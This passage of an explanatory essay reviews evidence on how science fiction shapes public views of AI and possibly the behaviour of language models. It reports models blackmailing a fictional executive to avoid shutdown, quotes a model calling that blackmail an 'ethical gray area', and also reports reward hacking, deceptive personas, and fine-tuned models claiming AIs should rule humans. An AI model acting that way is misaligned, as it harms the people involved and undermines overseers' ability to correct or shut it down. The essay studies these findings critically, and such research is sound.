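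Asimov's laws of robotics are the main exception. One French respondent told Bode and colleagues that the laws already regulate robots, and was distressed that the military lobby was prepared to break them. An Indian respondent complained that the biggest films show AI weapons violating them. The laws come from stories of the 1940s and have never been binding outside fiction. People seem to have learned of them without reading the stories, much as people know of *Terminator* without having seen it.

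The preference for films matters because films tend to show open hostility more than condescension or private scorn. If people who know AI mainly from the screen expect an uprising, that may reflect the stories studios chose to film rather than science fiction as a whole.

Novels could still influence people who never read them, through screenwriters and engineers who do. A survey of the public would miss this influence, because someone who picked up an idea from a film would name the film rather than the novel that influenced it.

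### Correlation and cause

If a survey found that people who watched more films about hostile machines were more likely to expect machines to be hostile, the films might have caused the belief. But people who were already worried might choose such films, or a third factor, such as age or a gloomy temperament, might explain both.

Asking people directly whether fiction influenced them doesn't solve the problem. In the survey on AI weapons, 57 per cent of Indian and 51 per cent of American respondents said that popular culture had affected their views on regulating such weapons. When then asked how, half of the Indians and 42 per cent of the Americans said they didn't know. Seven of the Budapest students may have made the opposite error, since they denied any influence and then used science fiction to explain their ideas.

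Nader and colleagues found no significant link between getting information about AI from entertainment and believing that AI could take over the world. They did find a statistically significant link between that belief and thinking that entertainment portrays AI realistically. In their published counts, 108 of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic (24 per cent) thought AI could take over, compared with 33 of the 175 who found them unrealistic (19 per cent). However, the difference between those two groups alone could easily be due to chance.

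Even a larger difference wouldn't show that films caused it, because someone who already believes AI could take over the world will naturally find *The Terminator* more realistic. The people who found entertainment realistic were also more optimistic about AI and far more likely to think they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI, so they weren't simply frightened.

Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence because it makes it less likely that their opinions shaped what they watched, rather than the reverse. Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later and tested whether viewing habits in March predicted changes in opinion by the autumn. Watching science fiction did not, by itself, predict any change in support for AI.

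Watching science fiction did predict change in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day, the model predicted a support score of 2.89 out of 4 for frequent viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for those who rarely watched it. Among frequent viewers, however, it predicted 1.77 for people who often talked about technology and 2.65 for those who seldom did. The researchers suggest that menacing machines are more interesting to talk about than helpful ones, so talking about the films made people warier. This is plausible, but they had no record of what anyone watched or said, and all the combinations together explained only about one percentage point more of the variation in opinion.

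If fiction affects attitudes, the effect also may not match the mood of the story. In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more likely to support developing technology to upload human minds to computers. Each additional point on a four-point viewing scale was associated with about 0.3 points more support on a five-point scale. Yet some of the best-known stories about uploading are grim, including episodes of *Black Mirror* in which people imprison or torture digital copies of people. The stories may have made the technology seem exciting anyway, or people who like new technology may watch more science fiction.

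### Fiction in political and press argument

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, with Cave and Dihal among its authors. The report credits the *Terminator* films with shaping public perceptions of AI since 1984. The surveys partly support this, since *Terminator* is the title people most often think of, but they don't show that the films changed what people believe about real machines.

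According to Nader and colleagues' summary of the report, many people think that worry about nuclear power helped make it safer, and similar pressure might make AI developers more careful. But strong distrust can also damage the credibility of experts, as it has in climate research. A film with a wrong forecast might still be useful if it frightened people about a real danger.

Politicians have cited fiction in a dispute about a real machine. The New York Police Department acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020. The robots reminded many residents of "Metalhead", a *Black Mirror* episode in which similar robots hunt people, and City Council members pointed out the resemblance when they denounced the deployment. Nader and colleagues report that the contract ended early, in April 2021.

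The comparison was effective politics, but it doesn't show that fiction ended the contract, since people can object to police robots without having seen *Black Mirror*. The council members also didn't need to claim that the robot dogs would want to hurt anyone, because a robot that people control can be dangerous because of what they order it to do. Many respondents to the survey on AI weapons feared this too.

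Journalists sometimes attribute motives to machines. A *New York Times* article from June 2020 mentioned a "malevolent artificial intelligence gone amok". But when Brewer and colleagues examined 114 news stories from eight American outlets that year, 55 per cent presented AI as a source of progress and 33 per cent as a danger that might get out of control. People in the public mentioned dangers more often than benefits, so the news alone doesn't explain their fears.

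Researchers still complain about the coverage. In the pilot study *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, nine of the ten British interviewees and four of the eight Canadians brought up hype and exaggeration. One objected that reporters treat AI as though it came "from the films". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2024) also blamed Hollywood and science fiction for the dominant stories about AI, and worried that these stories distract people from present problems.

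One of these experts extended the complaint to non-fiction. The expert said that Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell vivid stories in their books about how advanced AI could go wrong, but that a risk isn't necessarily the greatest one just because it is easy to talk about. This is a fair warning, though that doesn't make a risk smaller either.

People can also blame films to avoid an argument. In 2010 the media researcher Jenny Kitzinger called this the "sci-fi alibi", criticizing people who dismissed public concern about new technology as a product of science fiction. According to Vicsek and Pinter, her research on biotechnology in Britain found that most people didn't treat films as a simple guide to the future. Surveys haven't established that voters fear AI only because of *The Terminator*, so an official who says this is assuming the cause.

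Some organizations now want to supply different stories. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has held contests for short stories set in a plausible and pleasant 2045. A 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing included a workshop on imagining future worlds. Vicsek and Pinter favour backcasting, an exercise in which a group agrees on a future it would like and then works backwards to find the steps that would lead there. They warn that the results could serve wealthy countries and technology firms unless other people help to choose the future. Companies that sell AI also have an interest in the public imagining a good outcome.

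## What experiments with readers and viewers show

Unlike a survey, an experiment can distinguish people whom a film made wary from wary people who like that kind of film, because the researchers decide who watches what. If they assign people at random, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and those differences tend to even out in large groups. If the groups then give different answers, the film is the likely cause.

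When one group reads a story and the other reads nothing, any effect may come only from the information in the story, which a leaflet could have supplied. Researchers can check this by giving another group the same facts without a plot.

### Stories about helpful robots

Martina Mara and Markus Appel's *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015) made this comparison with 75 visitors to a museum in Linz, Austria. The visitors met the Telenoid, a humanlike, puppet-sized robot that a distant person can talk through. Some first read a one-page science fiction story in which a Telenoid helps two people have a conversation. Others read a one-page leaflet that covered the same points about the robot's appearance, functions and purpose, and the rest read nothing. Each visitor then sat on a sofa with the robot on their lap for five minutes. A museum employee, who didn't know what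 they had read, asked them simple questions through it, such as how they had travelled there.

The visitors who had read the story found the robot less eerie, while those who had read only the factual leaflet or nothing felt uneasy, according to OnFiction (2015), a blog on the psychology of fiction. *Tell Me Your Story, Robot* (2013), an earlier report on the same visitors by Mara, Appel and colleagues, gives figures for two other measures. On a seven-point scale, the story group rated the robot's usefulness at 5.24 on average, against 4.50 for the leaflet group and 3.92 for the group that read nothing. The story group's willingness to have such a robot at home averaged 3.95, against 2.74 and 2.94. On that question, the story and leaflet groups differed by about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), which psychologists usually call a large difference.

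This is good evidence that this story changed how people felt about this robot a few minutes later. It is weaker evidence about stories in general, because the experiment used only one story and one leaflet, and a livelier leaflet might have had the same effect. The Telenoid also has no motives to worry about, since it only passes on what a person says.

In *Meaning Through Fiction* (2016), Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 people from introductory social science classes to watch one of two full-length science fiction comedies. One was *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory and the robot that looks after him. The other was *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which journalists interview the inventor of a time machine and robots play no part. Everyone answered questions about robot carers straight afterwards and again about two weeks later.

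The robot film gave people a clearer idea of what such a robot could do. The difference was 1.00 point on a five-point scale at first and 0.97 two weeks later. The robot group's willingness to buy or use such robots was only 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 points higher later. Chance could easily produce differences that small, although the paper's abstract links the film to greater willingness.

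The film's link to willingness has three steps. People who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of robot carers, people with a clearer idea were more likely to feel that robots fitted their own principles, and people who felt this were more willing to use one. Appel and colleagues calculate that this chain raised willingness by about 0.3 points on both occasions. Random assignment supports only the first step, because the experiment randomized only whether people saw the film. Someone who already liked robots might have scored highly on all the later questions.

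Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a robot better might put some people off, which would cancel out the benefit. The film may also have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect. With about 28 people in each group, researchers will usually miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

The robot was helpful in both experiments. Appel and colleagues expect that stories that present technology as a dangerous result of human arrogance might have a more negative effect, but they didn't test one.

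### The same robot, fictional or real

People's opinion of a robot may also depend on whether they think it exists. In *Attitudes toward robots*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Naneva (2021) presented identical robots as either fictional or real. She needed three pilot studies to find a presentation that people believed. In the main experiment, people who thought the robots were real gave more favourable opinions of them, and of robots in general. The two groups did not differ in their implicit attitudes, which psychologists measure through quick associations.

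In a second experiment, Naneva showed people pictures of either fictional or real robots. People again favored the real robots, but this time in their implicit attitudes and not in their stated opinions. Each experiment found the preference only on the measure where the other didn't, so it is hard to be confident about either result. The two sets of pictures also showed different robots, some of which may simply have looked nicer.

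These results seem to conflict with the Linz results, where fiction helped. But the visitors there were about to hold the robot in the story, so they had no reason to doubt it existed. Calling a robot fictional also doesn't tell people what it does in the story. The label may remind them of the *Terminator* films, or they may think more highly of a machine that somebody has got to work.

### Reminders of killer robots

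Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human deciding, often call them "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and describe the results on the politics website Good Authority.

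Young and Carpenter asked people which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half answered afterwards, so only the first half had just been reminded of science fiction. They also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile than a neutral description did. Neither the reminder nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already found that the phrase made no difference, and concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had.

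People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control how much science fiction people had seen. The reminder, which the researchers assigned at random, strengthened opposition among the keenest viewers. This is better evidence that fiction can matter, but it applies to a small part of the public.

Young and Carpenter suspect that films have little effect on most people's views of such weapons. Their experiment can't settle this, because both halves of the sample had already seen films like these. It shows that reminding people of the films has little immediate effect, but years of watching them might have influenced everybody. When people explained their fears in their own words, though, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections.

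*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction that was not about AI. People who read or watched it became more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not lose trust in politics. Perhaps they paid more attention to how the heroes fought back than to how bad the government was. A story about a cruel machine could make readers more supportive of resistance without changing their view of the motives of real machines.

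### Telling people what a chatbot wants

The experiment that comes closest to testing a belief about machine motives did not involve a story. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to talk to a chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend who needed mental health support. Beforehand, they told a third of the people that the chatbot cared about its users, a third that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Pataranutaporn says in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* that science fiction about AI companions influenced the research.

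The motive statement was the only difference between these groups. About half the people in each group talked to a program based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the others talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. The table gives some average ratings from the study's supplementary data, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Chatbot and statement | "Caring" | "No motives" | "Manipulative" |
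|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3: I would recommend it | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| GPT-3: gives effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA: is trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

With GPT-3, the group told to expect a caring chatbot trusted it about 0.8 standard deviations more than the group told to expect a manipulative one. The group warned about deception also trusted the chatbot less than the group told it had no motives, but rated it about as highly on everything else, including its advice. With ELIZA, the statements made no significant difference to any of these ratings, probably because it was so repetitive and confusing that people disliked it whatever they had been told.

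According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88 per cent of the caring group and 79 per cent of the neutral group believed the researchers' description of the chatbot, but only 44 per cent of the manipulative group did. Liu, one of the researchers, suggests that a warning makes people form their own opinion. Half an hour with a polite chatbot may then have persuaded many of them that the warning was wrong.

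The researchers also measured how positive or negative each message was. Among people who decided that GPT-3 was manipulative, both their messages and GPT-3's became more negative as the conversation went on. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes this as a "hostile feedback loop" that begins with people's preconceptions, and suggests that fiction could make our fears of AI come true in this way.

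The data don't fully support that claim. For this analysis, the researchers grouped people by the motive they saw in the chatbot at the end, rather than the one they had heard about at the beginning. Some may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because their conversation was unpleasant. The change was also small, roughly a tenth of a point over 50 messages on a scale from −1 to 1. A feedback loop is plausible, since a language model responds to the tone of what people write. But to show that preconceptions cause one, researchers would have to find the same trend when comparing the original assigned groups.

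A chatbot can also be manipulative without being contemptuous. A swindler, for example, may think highly of the victim's intelligence and plan more carefully because of it. The researchers never told participants that the chatbot thought it was better than them.

In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's opinions of AI more broadly. In April 2023, when many people had hardly used a chatbot, they assigned 220 people either to have a short conversation with one based on GPT-3.5 or to have none. The conversation made people less afraid of that chatbot and gave them a more realistic idea of its abilities. It also reduced their fear of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but not in more speculative ones, and it didn't change their hopes for what AI could do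 for society.

It makes sense that the speculative fears survived, because a pleasant, casual chat is poor evidence of what a far more powerful system would do. People may therefore keep relying on stories for their ideas about such systems even after using a chatbot. But Schmidt and colleagues didn't ask where those ideas came from, and most people have used chatbots much more since the study.

### Alarming articles

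More recent experiments have mainly used non-fiction. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), by Hou, Hao and colleagues, tested whether people think differently about AI after reading descriptions that make it sound human. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans several pages of articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that choose what to show people online. One version was anthropomorphic and said, for example, that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the same sentence in the other version referred only to the mechanisms behind the models.

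After excluding people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 815 participants. Reading the humanlike wording once made little or no difference to their views on losing control of AI, on its effect on society or on most other questions. Critics often assume that such language misleads readers, and it might still do so over years.

Another 97 of the participants read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety tests. The results were inconclusive about whether the articles changed their views on the risk of people losing control of AI, which is closer to the plot of *The Terminator*.

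The evidence for these changes is less secure than it looks, because Hou and colleagues had no control group and only compared readers' answers before and after the articles. Every reader answered one set of questions about safety tests before the articles and a different set after, so the second set may just have invited more pessimistic answers. The question about society was the same both times, but readers who had just finished several pages about disaster may have guessed what answer the researchers expected.

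The articles could also have influenced readers by giving them reasons, which stories often don't do. A frightening article and a frightening film might worry people equally but for different reasons, and only the article's readers could explain why they were worried.

### Contempt against indifference

To test whether stories give people their ideas about machine motives, researchers would have to change the machine's motive and keep the rest of the story the same. A search found no experiment that compared a story of machine contempt with one of machine indifference.

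The story of the machine that paves over a town would suit an experiment. One group would read a version in which the machine decides that creatures as slow and forgetful as the residents don't matter, and a second group would read a version in which it examines the soil and never thinks about them. A third group could read a factual report of the same events that leaves out the machine's reasons, and a fourth could read an unrelated story of the same length.

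*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes experiments with a similar design. In one, participants read one of two sets of facts about an AI called Corion, matched except for whether it could feel. Everyone then read the same description of Corion's working day, so only the facts about feeling could explain a difference in their reactions.

The researchers would first need to check what readers thought the machine's motive was, for example by asking whether it would have spared the town if the residents had been cleverer. Readers of the contemptuous version should say yes and readers of the indifferent version no. If many readers of the indifferent version also said yes, they would be reading contempt into the story.

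Researchers could mainly ask people why a real AI would be most likely to harm a lot of people, a question the surveys left out. They could also ask which precautions people favoured. Someone who expects contempt might want to teach machines to respect people, while someone who expects indifference might care more about limiting what machines control.

Fear alone would be a poor measure, because both stories might raise it equally. Fear may also be harder for a story to change than ideas about AI's motives. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments with AI-assisted stories about future risks, personalized for each participant. Compared with an ordinary written scenario, the stories increased support for protecting satellites from cyberattack by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. This may be because people had firmer opinions about science funding,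 which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Similarly, people have heard a great deal about dangerous AI but have probably thought less about why it would be dangerous.

Researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 across all four, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. They would also need several pairs of stories by different authors, since a result from a single pair might be due to one memorable sentence. A second survey two weeks later, like the one after *Robot and Frank*, would show whether the effect lasted.

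People's opinions about an imaginary machine may not match how they would treat a real one. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) discuss this problem for all experiments on technology that doesn't exist yet in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, and recommend measuring behaviour as well as opinions. In some of the experiments they describe, people played games with software in which both sides did better by cooperating. Participants cooperated less with a benevolent machine than with another person, because they thought it was acceptable to exploit a machine. Researchers could have people play such a game after reading a story about a machine that despises humans, to see whether they treat the software any worse.

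## What experiments with language models show

Researchers can control a language model's training data much more closely than they can control what a person watches. A research group with enough money can train two models that differ almost only in whether their training data mentions *The Terminator*, but nobody could raise two groups of children who differ only in whether they have heard of the film.

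Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They may add a shorter stage called midtraining, with better or more specialised text. The result, a base model, can continue almost any kind of writing but doesn't yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding answers that people or other programs prefer. Part of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers can also fine-tune a finished model to see how it changes.

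Stories about HAL 9000 and Skynet appear mainly in a model's pretraining data. If they affect how the finished assistant behaves, the effect has to persist through post-training, when developers try to make the model helpful and harmless.

### Learning what an AI is like

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that a language model behaves badly partly because its training text describes AI behaving badly. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting being switched off. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that training a model to predict a blog post about powerful models having bad goals may make it more likely to adopt bad goals itself.

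The hypothesis holds that a model learns from its training text what sort of character an AI is, and plays that character when a prompt identifies it as an AI. This goes beyond being able to write a speech for AM, which a well-read person can also do. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a harmless demonstration. Researchers fine-tuned a model on statements that a company named Latent makes a chatbot named Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When a prompt identified the model as Latent's AI, it answered in German.

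Something similar has happened by accident. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published transcripts from research on a deceptive AI. In a passage that Transformer quotes, the company reports that its Claude 4 model sometimes took on that AI's persona during training, probably because its training data included the transcripts. This supports the idea that models pick up roles from text about AI, but it doesn't show that they pick them up from fiction, because the transcripts came from research.

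Turner told the publication Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in models looks suspiciously like what people had predicted online. He acknowledged that the predictions may have been accurate, or that researchers may look only for the behaviour they already expect.

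His original post cites a case in which the training text that most influenced a model's answer was about HAL 9000. A reader replied that the next most influential passage showed the model could learn the idea of self-preservation without fictional machines. Human writing is full of people trying to stay alive, so removing text about HAL from the training data wouldn't remove the idea.

Turner doesn't want pessimists to keep quiet about AI. In a note added to his post, he says their silence would make little difference among trillions of tokens of training data, and that developers should change how they train models instead.

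### Models with different reading

To test the hypothesis, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is very small by commercial standards. The main comparison used four mixes of text:

- Ordinary text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
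- Filtered text, from which they had removed most discussion of AI. They filled the gap with more of the remaining text.
- Ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs do the wrong thing, making up about 1 per cent of the total.
- Ordinary text plus a similar number of invented documents in which AIs do the right thing.

Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million invented documents, which included research papers, news reports, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

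The researchers then gave each model questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and must choose whether to make it follow the developers' goals or only appear to follow them while secretly serving the model's own. Another language model wrote 4,174 such questions from books, blogs and podcasts on AI safety. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of them but not the other 1,503, so the researchers could check whether a model had learned anything beyond the situations it had read about.

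The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned answer. The fourth row shows an additional model, which was trained on the misaligned documents only during midtraining, and on about a tenth as many.

| Text about AI | Covered topics, base model | Held-out topics, base model | Covered topics, after post-training | Held-out topics, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
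| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect. They reduced misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent, and from 40 to 6 per cent on topics that no document covered, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answers. But the questions on those topics came from the same kind of source and posed the same kind of dilemma as the others. Tice and colleagues suggest that the documents may have worked so well mainly because they resembled the test.

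There is less evidence that bad examples do harm. When the misaligned documents ran all the way through training, they raised the rate on covered topics by only six points and didn't raise it on the others. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so 51 per cent may reflect confusion as much as bad intentions. The researchers trained only one model on each mix, and two models trained on the same text can differ by chance, which could explain a difference of six points but almost certainly not one of 36.

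The model trained on the misaligned documents only in midtraining chose the misaligned answer well over half the time, including on held-out topics. This result is harder to dismiss. Text seems to have more effect when it comes late in training. Most science fiction appears earlier, scattered through a huge body of text, but a developer could easily add a collection of stories near the end.

### What the filter removed

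Filtering reduced misaligned answers from 45 to 31 per cent, which shows that ordinary writing about AI made this model's answers worse. The result doesn't show which kind of writing had this effect, because the filter removed several kinds at once. It removed any document that mentioned one of 32 fictional machines, such as HAL 9000, Skynet or GLaDOS, the computer in the *Portal* video games. It also removed documents that named AI companies or safety organisations, and documents that used any of 151 general terms, including "large language models" and "transformer". Documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous" were removed too.

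The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. This included a news report about a public meeting on military ethics that mentioned a robot for finding land mines, and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking. The filter therefore removed fiction, safety research, journalism and a lot of technical writing, and the absence of any of these could account for the 14 points.

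Filtering may also have worked by leaving the model with so little information about AI that it treated the question about its successor as one about an honest employee training a replacement, and chose the more decent answer. That would still be a benefit, but it might disappear as soon as the model learned that it was an AI.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction about good characters. One collection had 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has an AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about an admirable character represented by a special symbol. Both collections worked much less well than the invented documents. The researchers think that too much of each story is about scenery and other characters, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story to a decision about deceiving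 its developers.

If stories about good machines affect a small model so little, those about bad machines may not affect it much either. But the two collections were about everyday kindness, while stories like *2001: A Space Odyssey* are about a machine that resists being switched off, a subject much closer to the test.

The test didn't measure whether the models looked down on anyone. The closest measure was a separate personality questionnaire that covered narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Base models trained on the aligned documents scored lower on the last two than those trained on ordinary text or the misaligned documents. The researchers don't report the same for narcissism, the trait closest to contempt, and post-training removed most of the differences.

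### Whether post-training wins

The main objection to the hypothesis is that pretraining hardly affects how a model behaves once developers have finished training it. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued this in 2025, before *Alignment Pretraining* appeared. The group had published a well-known scenario in which AI goes badly wrong, and some readers had complained that such writing might cause what it predicted. The group replied that Claude behaves like the assistant its developers trained and hardly at all like the Terminator. Claude even seems to share its developers' interest in animal rights, which the average internet writer and the average fictional robot do not have.

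AI Futures Project also discusses an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a high score. Researchers trained one model on invented documents that described Claude as a habitual reward hacker, and another on documents that said Claude never reward hacks. The first model cheated more, but even fairly simple post-training removed most of the difference.

The results in the table partly support this objection. Post-training narrowed the gap between the ordinary and filtered models on covered topics from 14 points to 4, although it was about 10 points when the prompt began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout ended up better than the ordinary one, with 27 per cent against 35. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with plenty of examples of bad behaviour may more easily learn what to avoid.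 A reader who commented on *Alignment Pretraining* similarly argued that filtering removes most of the text from which a model could learn which AI actions are wrong.

If that is right, a model could benefit from training on text about AM, as long as its developers later trained it not to behave like AM. But the timing matters, because the model trained on such text only in midtraining was still worse than the ordinary one after post-training. The aligned documents also kept most of their benefit, so pretraining had an effect that identical post-training didn't remove.

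The post-training in this experiment was much simpler than what large companies do. The researchers gave the same test to OLMo 3, an openly available model of about the same size whose developers had not added the aligned documents. After its own, more extensive training, OLMo 3 chose the misaligned answer 15 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the model trained on the aligned documents throughout. The two models differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that developers can reach a similar score in other ways.

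It is also unclear how further training for a harmless purpose affects a finished model. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that such training made models return toward their old rates of misalignment. In the later version, models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks kept roughly the same rates they had after post-training.

### A blackmail test and its explanation

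Anthropic's evidence concerns its own models, which are much larger, and begins with a test the company published in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the test. A model is given control of email at an invented company, Summit Bridge, and information that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and several other companies' models did so in about 80 per cent. The researchers had designed the situation to encourage blackmail, so these figures don't indicate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

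In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues consider three explanations for such behaviour. The training meant to make Claude harmless might have rewarded it by mistake, or the training meant to make Claude capable might have done so. The third possibility is that post-training didn't cover this kind of situation, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour this last explanation. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the test put it in charge of an email account.

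They suspect science fiction's influence partly because the test reads like the opening of a thriller, and they think Claude fell back on continuing it as the AI in a thriller would. They write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used a randomly chosen name. If the model had only been working out how to achieve its goal, the name should have made no difference. The result suggests that post-training had attached good behaviour to a character named Claude, and that the model lost some of it when playing another character. It doesn't show what that other character was based on, which might be a fictional computer or one of the many ruthless humans in the model's training data.

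To test this more directly, Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories in which AIs act according to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of them noticeably reduced misbehaviour. In a larger experiment, the researchers combined stories with documents about the constitution, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

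Many of the later stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and described what the AI character was thinking as it set a boundary or kept its temper. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure which feature of the stories mattered, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

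These results are more encouraging for fiction than those of Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models are more capable, and its stories explain the characters' reasons, whereas the kind AI in *Huckleberry Finn* may not have explained its own. The two groups also used different tests, so it is unclear which of these differences led to the more encouraging results.

### A cure that doesn't identify the cause

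The stories helped, but this doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail. To show that, researchers would have to remove science fiction from a model's training data and find that the blackmail became rarer. Kutasov and colleagues didn't run this experiment.

Training without any fiction also worked. The researchers assembled conversations in which a user describes an ethical problem and Claude gives careful advice. The dilemma is the user's, so the conversations contain no heroic or villainous AI. Training on just 3 million tokens of them reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including the blackmail test, from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

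The quality of the reasoning seems to have been crucial. Training Claude on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations much like the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The advice conversations worked much less well without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, leaving the rate at 19 per cent.

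This fits the idea that post-training had left a gap that several kinds of good text could fill. The bad behaviour may have come from science fiction, but it may also have come from other sources. A science fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article thinks the whole theory is mistaken. In the writer's view, fictional machines resist being switched off because that is sensible if they have goals, and real machines may resist for the same reason. Nick Bostrom's argument that survival helps achieve almost any goal predicts the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone whether a model got it from a story or worked it out.

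The blackmail also isn't evidence of contempt. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce a typical piece of reasoning, in which the model writes that its goal is to serve American interests and that it can't do this after being shut down. It then chooses to use the affair as leverage, and calls the decision an "ethical gray area". It doesn't describe Kyle as stupid, slow or made of meat. It treats him as an obstacle and his marriage as a way to put pressure on him. The written reasoning may not reflect everything that led to the choice, but it resembles that of Bostrom's machine whose goal is to calculate more decimals of pi.

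### What the headlines claimed

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) and the Next Web article both have headlines that attribute the explanation to Anthropic but leave out the researchers' uncertainty. The articles themselves are more cautious. Ars Technica quotes "most likely", and The Next Web calls the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete.

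Anthropic contributed to the confusion. In a post on X, reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, the company said it believed "the original source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil". The post omits the "most likely" in the technical account. It also names a wider source, since such text includes news stories, essays by worried researchers and arguments on Reddit as well as fiction.

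The Next Web also misdescribes the remedy, reporting that Anthropic wrote stories in which AI characters face the same kind of trap and choose differently. Kutasov and colleagues did train some models on situations like the test, but they used transcripts of an AI at work for this, and the fictional stories weren't aimed at such situations. This matters because a model trained on situations like the test can pass it without becoming any safer elsewhere. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on such situations and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

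### Models that say AI should rule

The closest thing to contempt in these experiments appeared in "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to give users code with security flaws without disclosing the flaws. When the researchers then asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes gave malicious answers, and sometimes claimed that AIs are superior to humans and should rule or enslave them.

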